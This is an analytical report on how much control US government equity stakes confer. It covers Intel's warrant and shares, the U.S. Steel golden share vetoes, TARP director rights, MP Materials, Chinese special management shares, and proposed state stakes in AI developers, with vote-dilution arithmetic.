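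Commerce would not pay the $20. Intel would pay Commerce the gain on each share, in cash or new stock, as Intel preferred. At $24.80, the closing price on the day of the deal, the warrant would have cost Intel about $1.2 billion. At $55, roughly the price in early November 2026, it would cost about $8.4 billion in cash or 153 million new shares.

The cost is only about 3 percent of the company, and it can't go much above 5 percent however high the price goes. Intel's board would probably accept that for a sale that clearly made the company stronger. The warrant is more likely to discourage a sale that the directors are unsure about. It also gives Commerce something to bargain with, since Commerce could waive its rights for a buyer it liked.

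The warrant gives Commerce no say over how Intel runs the foundry, including which customers it serves, how much Intel invests in it or where it builds. Intel could let the business shrink, or close it, without triggering the warrant, because it would still own whatever was left. If the government's main concern was that the United States would lose its most advanced domestic chipmaker, the warrant covers only one of the ways that could happen.

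### What the government paid

The government got its shares at $20.47 each, about 17 percent below the day's closing price of $24.80 reported in CRN's *Intel's US Equity Deal*. At the closing price, the 433.3 million shares would be worth $10.7 billion.

Taxpayers got no discount if the $2.2 billion in grants that Intel had already received is counted as part of the price. The total is then $11.1 billion, or about $25.60 a share, slightly above the market price.

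The lower figure is the better measure of this deal because the government had paid the $2.2 billion in earlier grants before anyone asked for shares, and it could not have recovered that money by turning the deal down. It did give up some rights attached to the grants, including clawback and profit-sharing terms, but those rights were surely worth far less than $2.2 billion.

Trump gave a third figure on August 25, when he posted that he had paid "ZERO" for the shares and that they were worth about $11 billion. The price was zero only if the government would have paid Intel all $8.9 billion anyway. In that case, as Paisner argues, Intel's other shareholders gave up about a tenth of the company and got little for it. If Intel might have missed its milestones or faced years of delay, the government did pay something for the shares. The price depends on how much of the money Intel would have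 received without the deal, which nobody can now observe.

### After the deal

The stake soon became far more valuable. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning for Anyone*, values it at about $61 billion at Intel's record close on June 22, 2026, and about $24 billion on November 6. Both figures include any shares still in escrow. Even the lower figure is about $15 billion more than the government had agreed to pay.

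The government could not have sold at the record price, because the contract banned any sale for the first year and the record came two months before the ban ended. Since late August 2026, Commerce has been able to sell, but only through offerings spread widely among investors.

Some causes of Intel's recovery had little to do with the government. Bloomberg's *Intel CEO Who Won Over Trump and Musk Now Needs a Breakthrough* (2026) reported in May that Intel's processors were back in demand and that investors had begun to expect the company to profit from the AI boom. Apple and Tesla were interested in its factories. The article also credited Tan with winning over Trump and forging ties with the biggest technology companies.

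The government's rights as a shareholder couldn't have brought Intel a customer. Commerce can't instruct Intel's managers, let alone Apple's. But officials can praise Intel, introduce it to buyers, and remind those buyers that the government also regulates them. Shapiro's remark about customers is the best evidence that officials offered this kind of help as part of the deal.

Apple is the clearest example of how hard this help is to trace. On June 18, 2026, Trump announced that Apple had agreed to buy chips from Intel, and Intel's shares rose (Wheatley, 2026, *President Trump claims Apple has agreed to buy chips from Intel*). The record close came four days later. Apple had a commercial reason to want a second supplier, and the announcement does not show that anyone pressured it. But presidents do not usually announce a private company's choice of supplier, and Trump was speaking for a government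 that owned billions of dollars of Intel's stock. Other companies that need something from Washington could easily conclude that buying from Intel would help them.

The new investments are also hard to attribute to the government's stake. SoftBank signed its agreement before the government did, although the White House talks were already public. The following month, Nvidia agreed to invest $5 billion. Either company may have judged that Washington would not let Intel fail. If so, government favor lowered Intel's cost of raising money, and the same public commitment might have worked as well without the government taking any shares.

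The share agreement itself had narrower effects. It strengthened the board against dissident shareholders, made a foundry sale more expensive, and gave taxpayers a large paper gain. It also sped up Intel's funding and freed the company from most of its building obligations, but Commerce could have done both by amending the grants.

Trump called for Tan's resignation in August 2025, before the government owned any Intel shares. If he did so again, the contract would require Commerce to vote for Tan at the next annual meeting as long as the board nominated him, so the president would again have to rely on public pressure.

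Intel warned investors about the government's other powers as much as its votes. The company earned 76 percent of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and it cautioned that foreign subsidy laws might now restrict it there and that the government's ownership and regulatory powers could deter potential merger partners. The contract binds only Commerce, so another agency could still oppose the deal, and Intel acknowledged that a court or Congress might find it void. Paisner is asking for that outcome and for the shares to be canceled. It is unclear whether Intel would then have to repay the money or resume its earlier construction commitments.

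### The stakes that followed

Intel was soon one of many companies in which the US government held a stake. *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* (CBS News, around the start of December 2026) reports that Nvidia could be next. Ehsan (2026), in *Trump's Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*, reports that no agency publishes an official list, so every total depends on which stakes are counted.

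Hillman (2026), in *Washington's Growing Portfolio*, counted 37 deals worth $27.6 billion by the end of July, with Commerce involved in 24 of them. The Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard* (2026) counts companies instead of deals. It leaves out the DFC's investments, because Congress authorized those, but includes pending deals and unexercised warrants, so a company can appear on it before the government owns any shares.

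Most of the US government's stakes are well short of a majority. The Fulcrum lists 5 percent of Lithium Americas, 10 percent of Trilogy Metals and 15 percent of MP Materials, a rare earths miner. Even so, the government was the largest shareholder in most of the 12 companies where it held direct stakes in February 2026 (Lincicome, 2026, *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism*).

Many of the later deals give the government a possible future claim on a company more than a current say in how it is run. The Cato Institute describes an agreement with the nuclear company Westinghouse that gives the government a share of profits, which it can convert into a 20 percent stake. An agreement with ReElement Technologies, which processes rare earths, gives the government warrants. The government gets no shareholder votes from either agreement until it converts its profit share or exercises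 its warrants.

There is no authoritative count of how many of the 41 companies have given the government votes, board seats or vetoes. The totals don't show this because they combine common stock, unused warrants and U.S. Steel's golden share. Votes are probably fairly common, since many of the deals involve ordinary shares, but a contract can require the government to vote with the board, as Intel's does. Board seats and vetoes appear to be much rarer, and U.S. Steel is the clearest case of both. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that even when the government can vote freely, officials still have to decide whether and how to do so.

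## Obtaining vetoes and conditional rights without ownership

The government's single share in U.S. Steel pays no dividend, and the government can't sell it. Yet it gives the government more say over factories than the government's 433 million shares in Intel do. Private investors also separate control from ownership. Shobe and Shobe examined companies that went public between 2000 and 2021 with two classes of stock. More than a quarter gave insiders significant contractual control rights on top of their supervoting shares.

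A veto can stop a company from closing a factory but can't make it build one. Its value also depends on whether the government hears about a decision in time to block it and on what happens if the company goes ahead anyway.

### The takeover that produced a golden share

Nippon Steel agreed in December 2023 to buy U.S. Steel for $55 a share, about 40 percent above the market price. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign takeovers, found a threat to national security but could not agree on a response. President Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. President Trump ordered a new review in April and allowed the takeover in June, on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement with the government.

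The legal authority came from section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government "negotiate, enter into or impose, and enforce" conditions on a foreign takeover that threatens national security. *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a Harvard Law Review article, argues that this gives the golden share a solid legal basis. Courts cannot review the president's finding that a takeover is a threat, so companies have difficulty arguing that a condition goes further than the threat requires. They can still bring constitutional claims, and in *Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS* (2014) an appeals court held that the government must show companies its unclassified evidence and let them respond.

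CFIUS can approve a deal in return for a veto, which gives the government a much firmer basis than Commerce has for its Intel shares. But this depends on a foreign buyer. If an American company has only American investors, CFIUS has no deal to review.

### Which decisions need consent

The table combines the list of vetoes and end dates in Newsio's *Trump now wields sweeping veto power over U.S. Steel* (2025) with the summary in *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (2025), by Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, lawyers at Holland & Knight.

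| Decision that needs the government's consent | Last year of the veto |
|---|---|
| Changing the company's name, moving its headquarters from Pittsburgh or moving its legal home abroad | None reported |
| Closing, idling or selling existing American plants | 2035 |
| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant in Illinois | 2027 |
| Cutting employees' base salaries | 2030 |
| Reducing or delaying about $11 billion of promised investment | None reported |
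| Moving production or jobs abroad | None reported |
| Making major purchases of competing American businesses | None reported |
| Certain decisions on trade, labor and foreign sourcing | None reported |

The government's golden share in U.S. Steel is perpetual, but some of its most useful powers expire. In 2036, a president could still use the share to stop the company from changing its name, but could no longer use it to keep an existing mill open.

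US Steel's charter gives the vetoes to Donald Trump by name, or to someone he designates, while he is president. Under any other president, they pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments, according to the Associated Press' *US Steel takeover gives Trump special powers that future presidents won’t have* (2025). The White House replied that the government's golden share belongs to whoever is president. The difference may not matter much, since both departments work for the president.

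In November 2025 Trump designated William Kimmitt, an under secretary of commerce, to exercise the vetoes. The board seat went to David Shapiro, the Commerce lawyer from the Intel talks. The security agreement calls for an independent director. Shapiro may be independent of Nippon Steel, but he owes a fiduciary duty to U.S. Steel while working for the department that decides whether to give the company consent. The Obama administration avoided this conflict at General Motors by keeping government employees off the board.

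The government has several ways to learn that a covered decision is coming. U.S. Steel has to ask for written consent before it acts, and the government's director should hear about major plans earlier. The agreement also set up a Government Security Committee of three independent directors, who monitor compliance and report to the board and the government. These arrangements work less well against gradual decline. If the company spent too little on maintenance for years, a plant could become unviable before anyone proposed closing it.

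### Granite City

The government first used its new power within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel told workers at its Granite City plant that it would stop operations there in November. Commerce Secretary Lutnick warned the chief executive, David Burritt, that the administration would not allow it. U.S. Steel reversed its decision on September 19 and promised to keep supplying the plant with steel slabs "indefinitely," according to *Trump Uses ‘Golden Share’ to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025), from the steel industry association AIST.

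*Tools of Statecraft* describes this as a veto, but it may have been only a threat, because AIST's account mentions a warning and a reversal but no formal refusal of consent. The government had not yet filled its board seat, and the workers already knew about the plan, so the episode provides little evidence of how well the reporting arrangements work.

The accounts also differ on what would have happened to the workers. *Tools of Statecraft* says 800 employees would soon have been out of work, while AIST reports that U.S. Steel planned to keep paying them. If AIST is right, the intervention mainly kept the plant running.

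The government could not have used the share to make U.S. Steel modernize Granite City. Nippon Steel did promise the $11 billion investment program in the security agreement, and the veto only prevents the company from cutting it back. A government that wants new investment has to get that promise before it approves the deal.

The share also does not cover moving work to non-union plants within the United States, the decision that worried the United Steelworkers union most. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump ‘Golden Share’ Deal* (2026), a republished Bloomberg Law article, covered the first contract talks since the takeover. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor at Indiana University, thought the veto on moving jobs abroad helped the union because it gave workers a protection they would normally have to bargain for. But the union cannot use the veto, and Velazquez called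 it a "wild card" in the hands of a president who is not consistently pro-union.

### Enforcing a veto

The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government 'Golden Share'* quotes a charter clause that makes actions U.S. Steel takes without the required consent "null and void ab initio," or invalid from the start. The clause should work well against a merger or a change of legal home, which need valid corporate approval. It is less useful if managers shut down a furnace, because declaring the decision invalid would not restart it.

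The government also has a much harsher remedy. The White House's *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* allows the takeover only if the companies keep complying with the security agreement, so a serious breach could put Nippon Steel's ownership at risk. A president seems very unlikely to undo a takeover worth nearly $15 billion over one idle plant, so this threat is probably most useful against a major breach.

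*Tools of Statecraft* considers the government's rights enforceable but acknowledges that Sarah Bauerle Danzman, writing for the Atlantic Council, thought its enforcement options were relatively weak. The day after the deal closed, Eichelberger (2025) reported in *Nippon Steel's 'Golden Share,' largely symbolic, not aimed at US national security* that other observers questioned whether the government had gained much. These doubts have some basis, because earlier CFIUS agreements contained many of the same terms without a share. The share adds a board seat and a charter clause that can invalidate a decision. Granite City suggests that it also makes the company more likely to respond to a cabinet secretary's phone call.

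### Board seats after six missed dividends

The government can also negotiate a right that takes effect only if something goes wrong. Between October 2008 and December 2009, the Treasury invested almost $205 billion in 707 financial institutions through the Capital Purchase Program, according to GAO. Most gave the Treasury preferred stock that paid dividends of 5 percent a year, rising to 9 percent after five years. If an institution missed six quarterly dividends, the Treasury could appoint up to two directors.

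The Treasury could tell without an inspector when this right had begun, because the missed payments were owed to it. After five missed payments, it could also ask to send an observer to the bank's board meetings, but the bank could refuse. Banking Exchange reported that Saigon National Bank in California refused, although it had missed all 17 of its payments.

A bank's board is free not to pay a dividend, so missing one was not a breach of contract. The new directors could not order the bank to pay, or replace its chief executive, without other directors' votes. The Treasury Department's *Frequently Asked Questions Capital Purchase Program (CPP)* explained that the new directors would not be government employees or represent the Treasury.

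The Treasury rarely used its right to appoint directors. *The Carrot and the Stick* (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2021) found that 162 banks became eligible for a government-appointed director and only 16 received one. Finding suitable people was slow and expensive, and the Treasury gave priority to investments above $25 million. First Banks in Missouri, one of the first two banks to get new directors, owed more than $32 million in dividends and interest on a $295 million investment, according to American Banker's *Treasury Punishes Two Banks for Late Dividend Payments*.

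The threat of appointments affected more banks than the appointments themselves did. Mücke and colleagues measured how much a bank's total of missed payments changed each quarter. The total rose by one when a bank missed its next payment and fell when it caught up on old ones. It rose by an average of 0.77 to 0.80 among banks that had missed one, two or three payments, but by only 0.42 among those that had missed five. Among banks that had missed six, the average increase was again 0.77.

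This pattern is good evidence that managers wanted to avoid government-appointed directors. No other penalty began at the sixth missed payment, and a general improvement in the banks' finances would not explain why their behavior got worse again after that point.

The study also compared the 16 banks with similar ones that received no directors. After the appointments, profitability improved, the proportion of bad loans fell and chief executives' pay went down. The banks' shares also did better than those of the comparison banks. These results are less certain because the sample is small and the Treasury looked for banks where a new director could help. It may have known something about their prospects that didn't appear in the researchers' financial data. Still, the findings suggest that the appointments are unlikely to have done much harm.

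### Paying for a factory: MP Materials

The Pentagon's deal with MP Materials, the only company producing rare earths from a mine in the United States, was instead meant to get the company to build a large new magnet factory. Neither a veto nor a director could guarantee that.

In July 2025 MP Materials announced that the Department of Defense would buy $400 million of new preferred stock, convertible into about 13.3 million common shares at $30.03 each. The department also received a warrant to buy more shares at the same price. Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025) put the stake at 15 percent, which made the government the largest shareholder.

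The commercial promises probably matter more than the shares. For ten years, the government guarantees MP Materials at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the rare earth material used in strong magnets. The price in China was below $60 at the time, according to Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy. At a market price of $60, the guarantee would be worth $50 a kilogram, or $50 million per thousand tonnes. Chinese producers had previously hurt mines elsewhere by driving down prices. Under the guarantee, another price drop would cost the government money instead of bankrupting the company.

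The department also agreed to buy all the magnets from the new factory for ten years. With a guaranteed customer, MP Materials got JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs to commit $1 billion in construction financing. The company's board then tied some of its executives' share awards to milestones in the Pentagon agreements, according to a filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha. This gave the managers a personal reason to finish the project without the government having to direct them.

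As a customer, the Pentagon will know if the magnets don't arrive, but it would have difficulty finding another supplier. It could demand that MP Materials keep its promises or refuse to pay for missing magnets, but pushing the country's only producer into financial trouble would defeat the purpose of the deal. Kannan, Handler and Lange (2025) note in *MP Materials Corporation-Department of Defense Partnership* that the agreement also includes profit sharing, so the government would recover some of its costs if the business did well.

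Other recent deals tie ownership to an event. Part of the government's warrant in the mining company Trilogy Metals depends on the construction of a road to its mines in Alaska, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*. The government's agreement with Westinghouse lets it demand a stock market listing if the company's value is expected to reach $30 billion. This is one of the few rights in these deals that lets the government initiate an action. At that valuation, the government would get a fifth of the value above $17.5 billion, or $2.5 billion. The Washington Examiner's *List* (2025) calculates that this would be about 8 percent of the company's value.

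### One percent of a Chinese subsidiary

China's government has attached board seats to very small stakes in internet companies. The idea goes back to reform guidance of 2013, which encouraged "special management shares" so that media companies could raise private money while the state kept some control. In 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, ordered online news providers to adopt the system, according to Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares*.

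| Parent company | Subsidiary | State's stake | Reported board right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Technology | 1 percent, acquired in 2020 | One of three directors |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology | 1 percent, registered in 2021 | One of three directors |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | 1 percent | Not reported |

Weibo, which runs a social network similar to X, disclosed its arrangement in a filing to American regulators that the Daily Sabah described. ByteDance owns TikTok, but the state's shares are in a subsidiary that holds licenses for some of ByteDance's Chinese platforms. Mezha reported the Alibaba purchase.

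The state groups paid 2 million yuan for their ByteDance shares, the NZ Herald reported. That price would value the whole subsidiary at only 200 million yuan, or about $30 million, so the groups almost certainly bought the shares to get the board seat. That seat went to Wu Shugang, who had led the CAC division that supervised online commentary.

The other two directors can outvote the state's director unless the subsidiary's rules provide a veto, but they would be voting against someone from the body that regulates their business. ByteDance's subsidiary holds licenses that its platforms need, so the company has a strong reason to listen even without a formal veto. The CAC can also punish a company that ignores it, or order it to do something new, without owning shares.

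The shares may therefore be most useful for gathering information and applying pressure more quietly. Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown* linked the Alibaba purchase to the end of a two-year campaign of fines and blocked stock market listings. A director can object before a product is released, while a fine comes afterward and alarms investors.

Most of the public evidence is about who owns these shares, with little on what the directors have done. The effect on the companies would also be hard to measure, because the government bought into companies it already wanted to supervise while it was changing its regulation of the whole industry.

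### Do vetoes deter investment?

A company that can't close a plant may have to keep paying for it after demand falls. Investors who expect this will demand a higher return or put their money elsewhere. They may worry even more about a veto whose use depends on politics. After Granite City, Fortune reported analysts' warnings that investors might have to take this risk into account. Lee Howard Adler, a labor expert at Cornell University, called the constraints on U.S. Steel significant in a Bloomberg Law article republished by Portside, and said they would slow its wage negotiations. A company with less freedom to cut costs elsewhere has more reason to be careful about promising higher pay.

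Nippon Steel's decision to go ahead with buying U.S. Steel doesn't show how many other buyers the vetoes will discourage from making an offer. Supporters can point out that it paid nearly $15 billion, about what it had agreed to pay before the golden share, and increased its investment commitments. However, it had already spent a year and a half pursuing the deal and would otherwise have lost it. U.S. Steel's share price doesn't show this deterrent effect either, because the shares stopped trading when the takeover closed.

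*Tools of Statecraft* points out that companies accept vetoes and similar conditions to get a deal approved. If the government would otherwise block a takeover, investors can be better off giving it a veto over a few later decisions. This argument doesn't apply if officials would have approved the deal anyway and demanded the veto only because they had the power to.

A veto's wording can also reduce the harm it does. Friedman and colleagues summarize the veto on plant closures as covering existing facilities, so U.S. Steel could presumably build a new mill and keep the right to close it. The end dates let investors estimate how long the restrictions on existing plants will cost them money.

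The bank study is somewhat reassuring because shareholders did well at banks that received government-appointed directors, even though managers had tried to avoid such appointments. But those directors had to act in the bank's interest and needed other directors' support. At U.S. Steel, the president can refuse consent without anyone else's support and has no duty to act in the company's interest.

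## Counting the state's votes in an AI developer

The government got its vetoes at U.S. Steel through a review of a foreign takeover, and such a review would not cover an AI developer with only American investors. The 2026 proposals were for shares instead. OpenAI discussed giving the government 5 percent of its stock, and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to take half of every large AI company. The control that came with either stake would depend mostly on each developer's charter. At the leading American developers, founders, a foundation or a trust can choose most or all of the board.

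### OpenAI's offer

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen, including people who own no investments, a stake in the growth that AI produces. In June, President Trump told reporters that he would soon meet AI companies to discuss government stakes. He spoke of ideas in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner," according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. On June 6, Chen (2026) described talks with OpenAI whose details were still undecided, in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake*.

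The Financial Times reported on July 2 that OpenAI had discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake. The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, considers a financial stake the best way to share AI's gains with the public. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* added that OpenAI wanted other developers to give similar stakes. The shares might go into Trump accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children.

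Altman's stated aim does not require votes, because a fund could hold non-voting stock and still pass money on to households. If the shares went into millions of separate accounts, the owners would not vote as a block unless somebody held the votes on their behalf. The reports do not specify which class of stock OpenAI had in mind, which matters more for control than the size of the 5 percent stake.

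Others suspected that OpenAI wanted something in return. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the idea looked like a political move to win favor with the administration, which was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely. Patterson and Mallaby discussed a more commercial motive in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Mallaby thought Altman wanted to show investors, before OpenAI sells shares to the public, that the government would help the company find customers. He cited a report that Commerce Secretary Lutnick had called technology executives, including Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel as a supplier. OpenAI could get that kind of help even if the government's shares carried no votes.

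No agreement appears to have followed by early December 2026. Axios expected a deal to need an act of Congress, for the same reasons any gift of shares would.

Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a government stake in the company, a source told Reuters in July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The month before, the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and then lifted them. Anthropic has supported other ways of sharing the wealth from AI, including investment accounts for the public. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that taxes on the relevant companies could help pay for a universal basic income. Such a tax would raise money without giving the government any say in the companies.

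### The Sanders bill

The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on June 18, 2026, would give the government shareholder votes as well as money. His office explained in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that a new commission would vote the government's shares against company decisions that harm the public and for those that benefit it.

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would create a tax that companies pay in their own newly issued shares. Once a company has paid, the government must hold exactly 50 percent of its equity, including 50 percent of each class of stock. Existing shareholders keep their shares, but their ownership percentages are halved. The company must issue the new shares even if its charter does not authorize enough of them or gives shareholders a vote on the increase. AIG's common shareholders had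 such a vote, which delayed the government's conversion of its preferred stock until AIG found a way around the vote.

The tax would then keep the government's stake at 50 percent. If a company later issued stock to an employee or an investor, it would owe the government the same number of new shares. A company that underpaid would owe enough shares as a penalty to raise the government's stake to at least 60 percent.

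A company would owe half its stock if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI data centers, computing equipment for AI, advanced robotics or "AI services." The last term means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training used at least 10²⁵ calculations. The list covers far more than AI developers. Nvidia would qualify because it sells chips for AI data centers, and Intel probably would too.

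The bill would also have the Federal Trade Commission make companies with other businesses separate their AI business within 90 days, and the tax would apply only to the separated part. Alphabet would have to separate its AI work from its other businesses, and SpaceX would have to separate xAI from its rocket business. Large companies usually need a year or more for a separation like this, but the tax would still fall due if one missed the deadline.

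One of the bill's separation rules prohibits an AI company from being "held by any entity engaged in any business other than" AI, but the bill does not define "held." If it means "controlled," the rule mainly stops a parent company from keeping its AI subsidiary. If it covers any shareholding, Amazon and Google could not own stock in Anthropic, and neither could an ordinary pension fund. The narrower meaning is more plausible.

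The shares would go into a fund at the Treasury, and an Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote them. The president would nominate the commission's seven members, and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms. One would represent labor, for example, and another would need experience with AI systems. No more than four could belong to the same party, and the president could remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

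Under the bill, the Senate majority leader draws up the lists of nominees for four of the seven seats, and the speaker of the House does so for the other three. Senior members of the minority party have a right to be consulted on only five of the seats, although Sanders's office describes the nominees as coming from a bipartisan list.

The commission would have to elect as many of its own candidates to each company's board as its shares allowed. The bill would also change those directors' fiduciary duties so that they could put public goals ahead of profit. But the commission could not use its votes to coordinate how rival companies compete. If it voted to make every developer delay a product, a company could challenge those votes under this rule.

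The office estimated that the fund would be worth $7 trillion at the time. Congress could spend 5 percent of the fund's value each year, about $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 per person. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends but acknowledged that many AI companies were not yet profitable. The bill provides only that these payments shall not require a sale of shares, although Roll Call reported that the fund could not sell them. It is less clear whether the commission could sell shares for other reasons, and each sale would reduce its votes.

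The bill went to a Senate committee. Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress. It will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

### Who elects the directors

Of the five American developers below, OpenAI gives ordinary shareholders the least say over the board. Since a reorganization in October 2025, a nonprofit called the OpenAI Foundation has had the power to appoint and remove the directors of OpenAI's business. The foundation owned about a quarter of the company at that point, but this power does not depend on the size of its stake. The foundation has no shareholders, and its own directors choose their successors. A government that owned 5 percent of OpenAI, or even 60 percent, would have no vote on who sits on either board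 unless it negotiated one.

Anthropic divides the choice of directors between a trust and its founders. It began trading on Nasdaq in November 2026 after selling shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) put the proceeds at a record $81.3 billion. Buyers received Class A stock, with one vote per share.

Two other shares carry much more power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds the only Class T share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the holder of this share elects and removes a majority of the directors. This power grew over time. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) described a plan to let the trustees choose one of five directors at first, then two and finally three.

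Anthropic's seven co-founders control the only Class F share through a company they own together. The share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the trust does not choose. However many Class A shares Anthropic issues, together they can never carry more than 49.9 percent. Neither the Class F share nor the trust's special share entitles its holder to profits.

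The founders have to act together to control the Class F votes. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of them cannot agree, those votes follow the split among Class A shareholders. The Class F share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

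Employees also get Class E shares, which carry votes on a few matters. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust's control of the board is less secure than it looks, but ordinary shareholders alone still cannot remove it. Popular AI (2026) warns in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* against adding the trust's power to the founders' 50.1 percent, because the two apply to different elections.

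Alphabet and Meta have a more common arrangement, in which shareholders elect the whole board but founders hold shares with ten votes each. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together had slightly more than half of Alphabet's votes in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of Meta's votes with less than 15 percent of its stock.

SpaceX, which has owned xAI since February 2026, also has a dominant founder. Elon Musk reportedly held about 42 percent of SpaceX's equity and 79 percent of its votes before the merger with xAI and the public share sale in June. Both figures have changed since, but the merger and the share sale were almost certainly too small to end his voting majority.

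| Developer | Who chooses the directors | What outside shareholders can decide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | No board seats |
| Anthropic | The trust chooses a majority; the founders normally choose the rest | The founders' part of the board, if the founders disagree or Class F ends |
| SpaceX | Shareholders, with Musk dominant | Nothing that Musk opposes |
| Alphabet | Shareholders, with Page and Brin dominant | Nothing that both founders oppose |
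| Meta | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg dominant | Nothing that Zuckerberg opposes |

Anthropic has already created a stake of about 5 percent without control by putting 846.8 million shares, worth about $70 billion at the offering price, into its own Public Benefit Fund. The shares are Class N stock, which has the same claim on profits as Class A but normally no votes. Amazon and Google also hold Class N shares. If the government bought shares from either company, they would generally convert to Class A and gain votes, but only within the 49.9 percent limit.

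### Buying ordinary shares in a company with a dominant founder

A company with a structure like Meta's might have 900 million ordinary shares with one vote each and 100 million founder-held shares with ten votes each. All the shares have the same economic value, so the founders own 10 percent of the company, but they cast 1 billion of its 1.9 billion votes, or 52.6 percent.

The company now issues enough ordinary shares to the state to give it 5 percent ownership. The existing 1,000 million shares then make up the other 95 percent, so the new total is 1,000 ÷ 0.95 = 1,052.6 million shares, of which the state holds 52.6 million. Each of the state's shares carries one vote, which raises the total from 1,900 million votes to 1,952.6 million. The state therefore has 52.6 ÷ 1,952.6, or 2.7 percent, of the votes.

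The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| State's economic share | New one-vote shares | All votes afterward | State's votes | Founders' votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 52.6 million | 1,952.6 million | 2.7 percent | 51.2 percent |
| 10 percent | 111.1 million | 2,011.1 million | 5.5 percent | 49.7 percent |
| 50 percent | 1,000 million | 2,900 million | 34.5 percent | 34.5 percent |
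| 79.9 percent | 3,975.1 million | 5,875.1 million | 67.7 percent | 17.0 percent |

With 5 percent of the company, the state cannot change the result of any vote if the founders vote together. A 10 percent stake is more useful than its 5.5 percent of the votes suggests, because the new shares also reduce the founders' share of the votes to just below half. If every shareholder voted, the founders would then need support from the state or other shareholders to win a contested vote. The founders fall below half once the state's stake passes 9.1 percent of the company, or 100 million new shares.

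Founders may plan for the loss of their voting majority. Under Meta's charter, the company switches to a staggered board if the supervoting shares lose their majority, so a new majority would take longer to replace the directors.

To have a majority on its own, the state needs more new votes than the 1,900 million that already exist. That means owning more than 1,900 ÷ 2,900, or 65.5 percent, of the company. At AIG, a 79.9 percent stake carried 79.9 percent of the votes because no founder held supervoting stock. Here the same stake would carry 67.7 percent. That would still be enough to elect the whole board, but the company would have to issue almost four times as many shares as it had before. The founders' own directors would have to agree to issue them, and they have little reason to unless the company is about to fail.

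### Taking half of every class

The Sanders bill gets around this problem by taking supervoting shares as well. In the same company, the state would receive 900 million new ordinary shares and 100 million new ten-vote shares. Its votes would be:

- 900 million from the ordinary shares
- 100 million × 10 = 1,000 million from the ten-vote shares
- 1,900 million in total, out of 3,800 million, or exactly 50 percent

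But under many charters, including Alphabet's and Meta's, a founder's supervoting shares become ordinary shares when the founder transfers them. If the state's 100 million ten-vote shares dropped to one vote each, the state would have only 1,000 million votes in total. The other shareholders would still have 1,900 million, leaving the state with 34.5 percent of the votes (1,000 ÷ 2,900). This matches the 50 percent row of the table because the state would in effect have received only ordinary shares.

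The percentages would be the same if a law transferred half of each class of shares from its owners to the state. The state would then hold 450 million ordinary shares and 50 million founder shares. It would have 950 million of 1,900 million votes if its founder shares kept their ten votes each, and 500 million of 1,450 million if they dropped to one vote each.

Which of these results applies could depend on whether the shares are new or existing. A founder who hands over existing shares has clearly transferred them, which would normally reduce their votes. New shares come from the company, so no founder has transferred anything, and the shares would probably keep ten votes each. But under the bill, the Treasury collects the shares and then moves them to the fund, which a company might argue counts as a transfer. The Treasury could reply that the fund is only an account within the Treasury,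 so the owner has not changed. The bill overrides charter limits on issuing the shares but has no explicit rule about the votes they carry afterward. Congress could remove the doubt by adding one.

### Why exactly half is a deadlock

With 1.9 billion votes on each side, the state could block a merger or a charter change but could not approve either on its own. Delaware law requires more than half of all the votes that shareholders could cast. An ordinary shareholder resolution would also fail if everyone voted and the two sides disagreed.

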